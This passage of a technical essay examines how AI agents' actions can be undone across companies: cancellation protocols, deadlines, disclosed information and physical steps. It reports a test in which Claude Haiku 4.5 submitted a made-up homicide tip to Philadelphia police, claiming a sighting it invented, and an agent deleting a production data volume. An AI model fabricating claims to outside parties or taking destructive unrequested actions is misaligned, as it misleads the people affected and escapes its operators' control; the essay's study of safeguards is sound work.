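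Requiring approval only for severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but caught just 9 of the 29 attacks. A pre-approved budget for compensable actions is a better way to save time, because it removes requests where the possible loss is small and known. The manufacturer could let its agent risk up to €500 a day in cancellation fees before it has to ask for approval. The study did not include such budgets, so their effect on its figures is unknown. Chen and colleagues report that tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon, not counting the time spent waiting for approvals.

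The hardest steps to hold back are those where the agent needs the actual reply before it can continue. A queued acknowledgment works well for a confirmation email, because nothing else in the task depends on the reply. But in the parts order, the manufacturer's agent sends the drawing to find out whether the supplier can make the part, and it cannot learn that from a queued acknowledgment. If the gate holds the drawing until the supplier accepts, the order cannot proceed, because the supplier needs the drawing to decide.

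The manufacturer has to end one transaction when it sends the drawing and start another afterwards. Atomix allows this because whoever installs it chooses how much work each transaction covers. The steps then run in the same order as in the best version of the saga and have the same weakness, which is that a supplier that cannot make the shape will already have seen the drawing.

Providers can hold back some actions themselves, as Railway now does by delaying deletions for 48 hours. This delay is a reversal window, a period during which someone can still undo a step on known terms. Railway tells the agent at once, and truthfully, that the volume will be deleted in two days. The delay applies whichever tool or token the agent uses, so it doesn't depend on the customer's labels or adapters. According to a reply in the Railway help forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production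 data?*, the company is also separating backups from volumes so that one deletion cannot remove both.

A reversal window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, well inside 48 hours, but if an agent deleted a rarely used archive, it might be weeks before anyone noticed. The provider also has to offer the window and pay to store data that its customer has asked it to delete.

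## Can one company's agent ask another's to undo a step?

An agent can always ask, but current agent protocols mostly provide a standard request only for stopping work still in progress. Once the carrier has booked the truck, the manufacturer's agent has to ask for a cancellation in ordinary language or go to the carrier's website. Two older web services standards went further, and one has a message for reversing finished work.

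### A message for finished work

OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, worked on this problem twice. Its *BTP Committee Specification 1.0* (2002) contains the first version of the Business Transaction Protocol (BTP), and *Business Transaction Protocol* (Furniss, Dalal and colleagues, 2004) revises it. BTP offers two kinds of agreement. In an atom, either all participants confirm their work or none do. In a cohesion, the application chooses which work to confirm, so the manufacturer could collect reservations from three carriers and confirm only the cheapest. Each participant reports that it is PREPARED and then receives CONFIRM or CANCEL, much as in try-confirm/cancel. A participant may also confirm or cancel without waiting for the decision, and BTP has a CONTRADICTION message for cases where the participant's choice conflicts with that decision.

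The second standard, WS-BusinessActivity, deals directly with compensation. IBM, Microsoft, BEA and others contributed the drafts, and OASIS adopted version 1.1 in 2007 (Robinson, *WS-Transaction 1.1 has been committed*, 2007). The standard covers only the messages between a coordinator and one participant. It puts no constraints on how a service works internally (McRae, *WS-BusinessActivity v1.2 Submitted for OASIS Standard*). The carrier can therefore cancel a truck in its own way without giving the manufacturer access to its systems.

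Freund, Green and colleagues (2006) define the messages in *Web Services Business Activity*, a review draft of version 1.1. If the manufacturer runs the coordinator and the carrier is a participant, the exchange goes like this:

1. The carrier registers with the coordinator and is "active" while it looks for a truck. If the manufacturer changes its mind, the coordinator sends Cancel, and the carrier stops and replies Canceled. If the carrier cannot find a truck, it sends CannotComplete.
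2. Once the carrier has booked a truck, it sends Completed. The booking has now taken effect.
3. The coordinator must answer with either Close or Compensate. Close means that the activity has succeeded. The carrier replies Closed and can forget about it.
4. If the coordinator sends Compensate instead, the carrier runs its own cancellation and replies Compensated.
5. If the carrier cannot cancel the booking, it sends Fail, with a code for the cause. The coordinator acknowledges this with Failed, and both sides can then forget the activity.

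Cancel stops unfinished work, and Compensate reverses finished work. If the coordinator sends Cancel just as the carrier sends Completed, the carrier must ignore the Cancel and the coordinator must treat the work as finished. The coordinator can then send Compensate. Without this rule, the manufacturer might believe it had stopped a booking that the carrier considered final.

The Fail message is much less helpful. Freund and colleagues describe the state of the work after a Fail as "undetermined". The truck may still be booked, or the carrier may have cancelled it without returning the money. Once the coordinator acknowledges the failure, the protocol requires nothing more of the carrier, although this is when the manufacturer most needs to know what happened. The carrier must answer a Compensate message, but Fail is a permitted answer, so a carrier can follow the standard without ever compensating.

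The protocol also has no good way to end the period in which the manufacturer may ask the carrier to undo its step. Close ends it, but the coordinator decides when to send Close. An activity can have an expiry time, after which the coordinator may cancel or compensate on its own initiative, but a participant may leave then only if it has not yet decided to complete. A carrier that has sent Completed must therefore stay ready to compensate until it hears from the manufacturer. Waiting does not lock the carrier's records, but the carrier would still want a deadline in its contract.

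### How far did the standard spread?

Large software vendors supported WS-BusinessActivity. McRae lists statements of use from IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat for version 1.2, which made only minor changes. That version is dated 2 February 2009 (Vighio, 2010). JBoss's documentation describes an implementation in the WildFly application server, and SetGetWeb's *Web Services Business Activity support in the appserver* reproduces IBM's instructions for WebSphere.

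Support in a product is weak evidence that companies used the messages with each other, because a programmer could also use WildFly to coordinate services inside one firm. The two-month public review of version 1.2 drew no comments, perhaps because few outsiders were interested or because little had changed.

There is no direct evidence of why WS-BusinessActivity did not become a common way for companies to cancel each other's work. One plausible reason is that two companies that both supported Compensate still had to negotiate what it would cost and how long it would be available. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) similarly argue that the common format provided by earlier business-message standards did not remove the organisational work of connecting trading partners. Both partners would also have had to run the other web-services standards that WS-BusinessActivity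 depended on for addressing and security.

### What the agent protocols mean by "cancel"

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. Its CancelTask request applies to a task in progress, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* adds that an agent need not support cancellation, and that the requester should expect no further updates if it does. This describes stopping the work, not reversing anything the agent has already done. The protocol has an error for tasks that can no longer be cancelled, which General Intelligence Systems lists as TaskNotCancelableError. In Vectara's implementation, for example, trying to cancel a finished task produces an error.

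The Agentic AI Foundation lists nine possible task states in version 1.0 of A2A. They include completed, failed, cancelled and rejected, but none is for a task that was completed and later reversed. To undo a finished booking, the manufacturer's agent has to open a new task and describe the reversal it needs. A2A will carry the message, but the carrier's agent has to interpret it and may reject it.

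The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records consent to a purchase. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes its three signed documents, called mandates. An intent mandate states the user's goal and spending limit, a cart mandate states what the agent has selected, and a payment mandate records the charge. None of these is an instruction to reverse a purchase. They could help in a dispute about whether the agent had permission to buy, but they do not oblige the seller to take anything back.

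The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from Stripe and OpenAI, covers the checkout between an agent and a seller. According to Stripe's documentation, cancelling a checkout lets the seller release the stock when a customer leaves without buying. After checkout is complete, the seller informs the agent of changes to the order. Mohammadkhani and colleagues explain that a payment processor handles any refund. The refund is therefore a transaction between the seller and its processor, and the buyer's agent learns about it from an update.

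The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) also began in online shopping, but its documentation explicitly includes suppliers and procurement systems, so it could cover the parts order. UCP's *Checkout Capability* contains a Cancel Checkout request, which sellers should accept at any point before the checkout is completed or cancelled. Once completed, a checkout can no longer change. An unfinished checkout expires after six hours by default.

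A completed checkout becomes an order, which an agent can read through the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability*. Refunds, returns and cancellations appear in the order as adjustments. Only the seller can add these, and it should preferably add them as new entries without changing the old ones, as in a saga.

UCP defines a permission for "cancellation, returns, and other modifications", but the only operation on an order is Get Order. An agent could therefore have permission to cancel an order but no standard message for doing so. It has to follow a link to the seller's website, which UCP treats as the authoritative place for returns and other changes. Shopify's *Order MCP* has the same limit because its only tool reads orders. Shopify later added support for UCP's August 2026 version without changing its set of capabilities.

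| Protocol | Version or date | Request to stop unfinished work | Request to reverse finished work | Must the other side comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-BusinessActivity | 1.2, February 2009 | Cancel | Compensate, until the coordinator sends Close | It must reply, but may reply Fail |
| A2A | 1.0, in use in August 2026 | CancelTask | None; the agent can describe the request in a new task | No |
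| AP2 | 2025 | None among the mandates | None among the mandates | No duty to reverse |
| ACP | 2025; Stripe's documentation is undated | Cancel a checkout | None; the seller reports changes to the order | No duty to refund at the agent's request |
| UCP | 25 August 2026 | Cancel Checkout | None; the agent can read refunds and cancellations | Sellers should cancel open checkouts, with no such rule for orders |

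Two companies can add a request to undo a step if the protocol lacks one. UCP allows extensions, and an A2A agent can advertise any service, including one that cancels bookings. RAC proposes that a tool's description name the tool that compensates for it, which would help an agent find such a service. But each pair of companies, or each industry, would have to agree on what the new request means.

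### Cancelling the truck and the metal

Suppose the carrier has booked the truck and the supplier has cut €3,000 of the €8,000 worth of metal. The manufacturer's customer then withdraws, so the manufacturer no longer needs the parts.

The booking is already complete, so in WS-BusinessActivity the coordinator would send Compensate and the carrier would reply Compensated. The reply would not include the €200 fee unless the two companies had added a field for it. In A2A, CancelTask would return an error because the task is finished, so the manufacturer's agent would start a new task with a message such as "please cancel booking 4711". If the carrier's agent replied that it had received the request, the manufacturer's agent might wrongly record the booking as cancelled. In UCP, the agent would follow the link to the carrier's website and cancel there. If the manufacturer had paid in advance,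 a cancellation entry of −€1,000 (the €1,200 price less the fee) should later appear in the order.

The cutting is unfinished, so A2A's CancelTask applies. If the supplier's agent accepts it, the task's state becomes cancelled, but the manufacturer cannot tell from this that the supplier has already cut €3,000 worth of metal. Under WS-BusinessActivity, the supplier would have to send Fail, because Canceled would mean that it had successfully cancelled all the work. It would also send Fail if it had ignored the request and cut everything. UCP could record a partial result, because its adjustments can include the quantity of each item affected, but the manufacturer's agent has no standard way to request one.

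There is also no standard way to ask what an undo would cost before requesting it, and the carrier's cancellation fee may rise to €1,200 once the truck has set off. A separate price request would not fully solve this, since the truck could leave between the answer and the cancellation. A safer request would include a limit, such as "cancel booking 4711 if the fee is no more than €200". The carrier would check the fee and cancel in a single step, or keep the booking and report the new fee. The manufacturer might then prefer to keep the truck and use it for another load.

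### What to agree before a step runs

The companies can settle most of these points before the carrier books the truck or the supplier starts cutting. Here is what they might agree for the parts order:

| Term | Carrier's booking | Supplier's cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request the undo | The manufacturer's ordering agent or its head of purchasing | The same |
| Until when | Until the truck sets off | Until the machine starts on the last sheet |
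| At what cost | €200 | The price of the metal already cut |
| On what evidence | The request cites the booking and the agreed terms; the carrier returns a cancellation number | The request cites the order and the agreed terms; the supplier returns a count of cut and uncut sheets |
| Possible replies | Done, refused or unknown | Done, partly done, refused or unknown |

Permission to buy does not settle whether an agent may cancel, so cancelling needs its own rule. An agent with a €1,200 limit may have spent all of it on the booking, and cancelling could cost another €200 if the carrier does not deduct its fee from a refund. A valid signature is not enough either, because, as Eberhardt and Habiba point out, it shows which account sent a message but not whether the account's holder may commit the organisation. The carrier needs to know this because wrongly cancelling a truck can cost as much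 as wrongly booking one.

The deadline for undoing one step depends on the steps that follow it. If a later step can still fail at time f, the manufacturer needs a further time d to notice the failure and r to send the request and repeat it if necessary. The deadline w for the earlier step should then satisfy

w ≥ f + d + r

Suppose the supplier may refuse the job until noon on Wednesday. If the manufacturer's agent checks for replies every hour and allows three hours for retries, the carrier should accept cancellations until at least 4 p.m. that day. If the carrier's deadline is 9 a.m., the booking is compensable when the agent makes it but may not be by the time the agent needs to cancel it. The agreement should also specify whether the deadline applies to when the manufacturer sends the cancellation request or when the carrier receives it.

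Mohammadkhani and colleagues allow for a similar margin in their proposed payment protocol. The seller's offer also sets out the terms, including the refund window, a reference to the refund rules and the period for challenging whether the seller has delivered. The offer's identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the offer's full contents. The buyer's authorisation contains this identifier, so if anyone changes the refund window afterwards, the identifier no longer matches. The seller's own system calculates the refund, which suits charges that depend on when the buyer cancels. The proposal is a draft without measured results. It covers only the payment, so returning the carrier's fee to the manufacturer would not by itself stop the truck.

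Linking each request to exact terms is useful for all kinds of steps. Suppose the carrier offers a cancellation fee of €200, then sends a revised offer of €400. The manufacturer's log shows an acceptance, and the carrier's log shows both offers. Both logs are accurate, but they may not establish which offer the manufacturer accepted. Eberhardt and Habiba recommend that an acceptance cite the exact version of the offer being accepted. A cancellation request could cite the same version, so that both companies calculate the fee from the same text. They would still have to agree on what the text means, such as whether a truck has "set off" when it leaves the depot or when it leaves its previous customer.

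The replies need agreed meanings as well, because each requires a different response:

| Reply | What it should state | What the manufacturer's agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The final cost and a reference number | Records the compensation and continues with the next one |
| Partly done | What the counterparty reversed, what remains and the cost | Checks whether the remainder is acceptable as residue |
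| Refused | The reason and the term that permits the refusal | Stops repeating the request and refers the case to a person |
| Unknown | When the counterparty expects to know more | Asks again with the same idempotency key |

A refusal should cite a term of the contract, because the carrier may have a valid reason under the terms or may be refusing merely for convenience. The reply also needs to distinguish "refused" from "unknown", although WS-BusinessActivity uses Fail for both. If the carrier refuses, the manufacturer knows that the truck is still coming and can look for another load, but if the result is unknown, it might find a load for a truck that never arrives.

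The manufacturer will often have to treat a missing reply as "unknown", and repeating the request will not help if the carrier's system is down all afternoon. The agreement should therefore name someone at the carrier the manufacturer can call, and state whether a request that the carrier's system failed to answer still counts as on time.

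## What can be undone after information has been disclosed?

Terms like these can cover the truck and the metal, but they do little for step 3 of the parts order, in which the manufacturer sends the supplier a confidential drawing. Nobody can un-read a document, so the sender can only limit what happens next, for example by correcting a false statement or forbidding the reader to use what they learned. The main exception is when the recipient is a program, which can lose the information completely if no other copy exists.

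### Why deleting the file is not enough

Suppose the supplier declines the job and its agent reports that it has deleted the drawing. The agent may have deleted it from one folder while copies remain in a backup, in an engineer's email and in the logs of the company that runs the agent's language model. Even if every copy is gone, an engineer who looked at the drawing for a minute may have concluded that the manufacturer is developing an electric pump. If the supplier then offers pump housings to a rival, that offer is a dependent action, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

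Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that an agent's knowledge can always be rolled back, by cutting the later text from its context, but that its changes to the world can be only partly undone. Only different tools, not better planning, can reduce the loss from an action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. In their tests, an agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting step did about as well as one that started over, and it wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. However, the tools were simulated, so the tests didn't cover information that someone outside had already read.

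Whether a disclosure can be undone depends on who holds the information. The manufacturer can remove the drawing from its own agent's context, but it has no such control over what the supplier knows. Even for its own agent, removing the drawing undoes the disclosure only if the information isn't stored elsewhere, such as in a saved note or a message to another agent.

### Which disclosures have a remedy?

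Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible if it goes to outsiders, and a company cannot move it to a milder class by saving the earlier state first, as it can with some other actions. Each view fits some emails. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time and useless for the drawing, so the remedy depends on what the message contains:

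| What the agent disclosed | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Tell everyone who received it that it is false | Anything they did before the correction |
| A password or access token | Change it, so that the disclosed one stops working | Anything someone did with it before the change |
| A trade secret or medical record | Nothing restores the secrecy; the owner can only try to limit copying and use | What the recipient knows |

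For the first two rows, the harm depends largely on how quickly someone notices. Some secrets also expire on their own, such as a sealed bid once the contract is awarded and the prices are published. A diagnosis can stay sensitive for life, and the patient cannot change it as they would a password.

A false tip from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched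 the description, although the page contained no description.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, so the false statement stood uncorrected for 81 days. If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic had known about the tip for nine of those days. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip until Anthropic notified them, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

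A late correction was good enough here because no detective had acted on the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but the impact was minimal more because of a spam filter than because of Anthropic's monitoring. If a detective had read the tip in July, the police could have spent weeks questioning neighbours or raised a family's hopes. Anthropic's correction would have stopped further work on the tip, but it would not have recovered the time already spent or spared the family the disappointment.

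### Legal substitutes for undoing

US litigation has a procedure for taking back a document. Each side in a lawsuit may hand over thousands of documents, and sometimes includes a privileged one by mistake, such as a lawyer's advice to a client. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) allows the sender to notify the recipient and explain the claim of privilege. The recipient must then promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and any copies, and may not use or disclose the contents until the claim is resolved. If the recipient has already passed the document on, it must take reasonable steps to retrieve it.

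A disclosure can also forfeit the privilege. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) prevents this for a disclosure in a federal proceeding if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder of the privilege had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A company that lets an agent send out documents without any checks may find it hard to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

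The opposing lawyer may still remember the advice, but a judge has authority over both sides and can keep the document out of the trial, which removes much of its value to the opponent. A supplier, however, could use the drawing in its own workshop, where no judge would see it. The manufacturer can still copy the procedure into its contract, requiring the supplier to freeze the file on request, leave it unused during a dispute and retrieve any copies it has passed on.

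Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, for example if it no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as records the organisation must keep by law. Under Article 19, an organisation that erases data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

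This resembles a compensation sent to everyone who received a copy. If a clinic's agent wrongly sent a patient's record to an insurer and a laboratory, the clinic would need a log of both recipients to notify them. Article 19 requires only the notice, though. Whether the insurer must erase its copy depends on the insurer's own grounds for keeping it, and an employee who has read the diagnosis will still know it. Neither article applies to the drawing unless it contains personal data.

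The usual protection for a drawing is a confidentiality contract, in which the supplier promises not to use it for other purposes or pass it on. The contract also helps the manufacturer show that it has treated the drawing as a trade secret, which the law generally requires. But such contracts are hard to enforce. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner has to detect misuse, which in principle means monitoring every possible use of the information, and then gather evidence, go to court and demonstrate harm. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver, which found that many relationships with investors never formed, possibly because founders feared imitation.

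A supplier that hopes for next year's orders has a reason to keep its promise even if the manufacturer could never prove a breach. The contract is weakest with a company that the manufacturer will not deal with again, and a supplier that has just turned down the job may well be one.

### A recipient that can forget

A program can examine a document and keep nothing. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, used this to address a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Buyers cannot judge information without seeing it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Their simulated market works as follows:

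1. A buyer's agent receives a question and a budget, and asks for relevant documents.
2. Sellers' agents reply with prices and the full text of matching passages.
3. Software narrows the offers down to three, and the buyer's agent reads them and decides what to buy.
4. The market erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent may give its owner only what it has bought.

The test market offered passages from 725 research papers. GPT-4 was about 17% more likely to buy only the passage known to answer the question when it could read the passages first, rather than just their titles. When Llama 2 bought passages without inspecting them, its answers stopped improving once it had spent about $50 in market credits. These models are old, but newer ones would probably also benefit from inspecting passages before buying.

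The experiments tested buying decisions and did not test whether agents forget. The market controlled the buyers' agents, and the simulation erased any passage they rejected. A supplier that runs its own agent could save a copy of the drawing before the agent forgets it, then truthfully report that the agent had forgotten it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the method by letting the inspecting model consult the market again through further models. Any of those models that receives the confidential text also has to forget it.

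Stephenson and colleagues propose using secure hardware to take this control away from the recipient. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read its data. The seller's and buyer's agents both run there. The seller's agent reveals the whole invention, and the two agents bargain within a budget set by the buyer. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either agent refuses or time runs out, the program deletes the session.

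The incentive to disclose comes from a simple bargaining model. Suppose an invention is worth €100,000 with the buyer's investment and €40,000 to the seller without it. If the buyer could use whatever it saw without paying, the seller would reveal nothing and keep the €40,000. In the secure environment, the agents split the €60,000 gain equally, so the price is

€40,000 + ½ × (€100,000 − €40,000) = €70,000

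and the buyer gains €30,000. This is a theoretical result and not a measurement. It also makes ordinary disclosure look worse than it often is, because the buyer in the model always takes the invention if it can, whatever that does to its reputation.

### What the owner of a secret must verify

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat forgetting as a commitment, which is worth something only if the other side can believe it. They note that a program could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it. Secure hardware provides evidence through remote attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in a genuine protected environment. Before the manufacturer relied on this for its drawing, it would need to check several things:

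- **The program's code.** Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program deletes anything. Someone the manufacturer trusts has to read the code and make sure that it keeps no log.
- **The language model.** If the agent sends the drawing to a model outside the protected environment, the model's operator receives a copy. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protected processing on Nvidia's Hopper chips cost at most 7% in performance, so running the model inside is practical.
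- **Repeat runs.** A supplier that could restart the session with the same drawing could try different instructions each time. One-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets, are meant to prevent this.
- **The hardware.** Researchers have extracted protected data by observing timing and patterns of memory access. Stephenson and colleagues also recommend proof that the machine is in a cloud data centre, to guard against someone with physical access to it.

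One proposal is to split a secret among devices from several providers, so that a certain number of providers would have to collude to read it. The secret is then safe only if the colluders' expected gain is no larger than their expected penalty. If the gain would be larger, the seller should reveal only part of the secret, which means the scheme protects the most valuable secrets least completely.

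The manufacturer should not leave these checks to its language model. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer a buyer's questions about ten inventions. They varied what the models were told about security, and another model scored how much each answer revealed:

| Information given to the seller's agent | Average disclosure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
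| It is not in a secure environment | 0.30 |
| It is in a secure environment | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and an attestation check passes | 0.47 |
| The same claim, and the check fails | 0.09 |

An unsupported sentence, which a dishonest counterparty could easily supply, raised disclosure by almost half. All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checks were simulated, and newer models may respond differently. Ordinary software can instead verify the attestation and decrypt the drawing only if the check succeeds, so a model never has to decide whether the environment is safe.

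### What a refusal gives away

Even perfect deletion does not erase the agent's decision. In Schlegel and Sun's model, players who choose to forget something still know that they made that choice. If the supplier's agent inspects the drawing, refuses the job and then deletes the drawing, the supplier still knows that there was a drawing and that its agent turned down the job.

The refusal may reveal more than it seems to, because the supplier writes its agent's instructions. The supplier could tell the agent to accept only parts with internal cooling channels, and a refusal would then suggest that the part has none. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but twenty answers could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so the manufacturer should limit how many sessions it grants each supplier.

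The supplier could learn more if the program showed it a price even when there was no deal. If the agent could pick any of 10,000 whole-euro amounts, the price could carry up to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits, enough to encode one dimension of the part to four digits. Permitting only ten prices would lower the limit to about three bits.

Even one bit of disclosed information can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. They use the example to criticise methods that prove one property of an invention and hide the rest, but an agent's decision can leak a property in the same way.

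The program can reveal less by giving the supplier the same "no deal" message for every kind of failure, including a timeout. But the manufacturer needs to know whether to try again next week or look for another supplier. The program could send the reason to the manufacturer alone, if the supplier is willing to reveal the limits of its machines.

### The drawing in the parts order

Even in the best version of the parts order so far, a supplier that may be unable to make the shape sees the drawing. Secure hardware would split this step in two. The supplier's agent would first inspect the drawing in the protected environment. The supplier itself would receive it only just before cutting begins, after its agent had accepted the job and the manufacturer had booked the carrier.

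| How the manufacturer shows the drawing | Residue if the supplier cannot make the shape | Residue if the machine breaks down just before cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the file and later asks for its deletion | A disclosed drawing | A disclosed drawing |
| Sends the material and main dimensions first, then the file | Disclosed dimensions, or the drawing if the problem appears only there | A disclosed drawing |
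| Has an agent inspect it in secure hardware, then sends the file | The fact of the refusal | A disclosed drawing if the supplier has already received it |

Sending the dimensions first is the easiest improvement and needs no special hardware. But, as Stephenson and colleagues say of partial disclosure in general, the buyer may not know which properties to ask about. The supplier might accept a part based on its size and material, and only then see from the drawing that none of its tools can reach an inner surface.

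Secure inspection protects the drawing only from companies that do not get the job. If the manufacturer asks five suppliers for a quote and chooses one, it avoids four disclosures. If it asks a single supplier that turns down one shape in twenty, it avoids one disclosure in twenty orders. The company that cuts the metal has to know the shape, and anyone who measures the finished part will learn it, so the manufacturer still needs a confidentiality contract with the supplier it chooses.

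The supplier's agent can judge the drawing only if it has information about what the supplier's machines can do. The supplier may consider that information confidential too, so it would have to verify the program as carefully as the manufacturer does. The agent must also be able to decide alone, because if a difficult part needs an experienced machinist to look at the drawing, the manufacturer is again disclosing it to someone who cannot be made to forget it.

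## What does compensation mean for a physical action?

Once the supplier has cut the metal in step 4 of the parts order, no later action can turn the pieces back into sheets. Compensating for such a step means returning whatever is still intact, bringing machines to a safe stop or paying for the loss. Sometimes it is better to finish the job. Work on undoing agents' actions often leaves out physical actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes rollback mechanisms but focuses on agents in digital environments.

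### Gray's real actions

Cutting metal is one of Gray's real actions. They are one of three types, which he distinguished by what has to happen if a transaction aborts:

| Type of action | Gray's examples | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Writing to a temporary file | Nobody needs to undo it |
| Protected | Changing a database | The system must undo it |
| Real | Operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing | Nobody can undo it |

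A wing flap can return to its old angle, but the airplane will have moved by then. Gray also mentions the control rods of a nuclear reactor. Pushing one back in after an hour does not remove the heat the reactor produced in the meantime.

Gray explains database logs with the legend of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him undo the journey, but not the killing of the Minotaur.

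In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an undated Dr. Dobb's interview, Gray adds three examples: a drilled hole, a fired missile and a dollar bill handed to someone else. The bill is still intact, so the obstacle to undoing the handover is that another person now has it. Gray can ask for it back, but that is a new action, and the other person may refuse.

Gray's rule was to postpone real actions until the transaction commits. A cash machine can follow it by paying out only after the bank has recorded the withdrawal. The supplier cannot cut the parts last, because the carrier has to deliver them afterwards.

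### What it costs to stop

Suppose the order needs four sheets of metal worth €2,000 each. The supplier cuts them on Wednesday between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., taking two hours per sheet. Under the cancellation terms suggested earlier, which expire when the machine starts on the last sheet, the costs would be:

| When the manufacturer cancels | Metal already cut | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | None | €200 |
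| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | €3,000 | €3,200 |
| Wednesday, just before 2 p.m. | €6,000 | €6,200 |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | €8,000 | Too late; the cut metal can only be resold, scrapped or finished and used |

A fixed label for the cutting step would therefore be wrong for part of the week. Zhai and colleagues also count an action as irreversible if compensating for it is prohibitively expensive, so for a manufacturer with little money, the cutting step might become irreversible on Wednesday morning. Toolmakers' hints do not help here because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, they do not include a time limit for undoing an action.

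What compensation requires also depends on where the goods are. An uncut sheet in the supplier's warehouse can go back on the shelf within minutes. If it has reached the manufacturer, returning it takes another truck, which might cost another €1,200, and the supplier will want to check it for scratches. If the manufacturer has sold it, only the new owner can send it back.

### Returning, making safe and paying

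If the manufacturer cancels at 11 a.m., the supplier can return two untouched sheets to stock. This is physical restoration, which works only for things that are still intact. The half-cut sheet needs a separate rule because the unused half may be too small for another job.

The cutting machine needs to reach a safe state, in which nothing gets worse while people decide what to do. A safe state usually differs from the starting state. Here it might mean finishing the current cut, moving the tool clear and switching off. *Physical AI* (2026), a book about AI that controls robots and other machines, describes a robot whose grip slips while it is opening a vial. The cap may have moved and the thread may be partly undone, so returning the arm to its earlier position does not restore the vial. The robot should keep the vial supported and avoid adding force, then look again before choosing its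 next movement.

The book also recommends that commands to a machine expire. If no valid new command arrives in time, the machine enters a safe state that its designers chose in advance, instead of repeating the last movement. The right safe state depends on the situation, since an arm holding a vial can safely stay still above a bench but not above a heater.

The same caution applies after a crash. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out. If the controlling program crashes during a series of experiments, the system restarts, puts the robot in an error state and does not resume the work. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system waits for a person.

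Payment covers what the other two responses cannot recover. The manufacturer pays €3,000 for the cut metal, but the supplier still has the pieces. The companies' contract and the law determine which of them finally bears such a loss.

### When finishing is better

Suppose the manufacturer's customer has withdrawn, but the manufacturer could use the finished parts as spares worth €7,500. An uncut sheet is worth €2,000 and a cut one €200 as scrap. If the supplier stops after k sheets, the metal is worth

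€2,000 × (4 − k) + €200 × k = €8,000 − €1,800 × k

| Sheets already cut | Value if the supplier stops | Value if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €8,000 | €7,500 |
| 1 | €6,200 | €7,500 |
| 2 | €4,400 | €7,500 |
| 4 | €800 | €7,500 |

Cancelling is better before cutting starts. Once the first sheet has been cut, the two companies together do better by finishing the order, even though the right to cancel lasts another four hours. The calculation leaves out machine time, which the supplier might be able to sell to someone else. The manufacturer would also want a lower price, since it would not pay €20,000 for spares worth €7,500.

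Selling the cut pieces to another company might bring in more money than scrapping them, but the buyer would see a shape that the manufacturer wants to keep confidential. For the same reason, the supplier may have to cut the pieces up before scrapping them.

Forward recovery is also a natural choice in a laboratory. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) asked people to steer a robot arm remotely to repair three staged faults, and none of the repairs took the process back to the start. When the robot had stopped while moving a vial, the operator completed the move. When a vial holder was missing, the operator fetched it and put it in place. When the robot had dropped a vial, the operator picked it up and delivered it to its holder.

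In the experiment, people steering the arm tended to finish sooner with separate controls for tilting the gripper than with a single knob for all movements. The experiment illustrates forward recovery, but it had few participants and did not compare finishing the task with undoing it.

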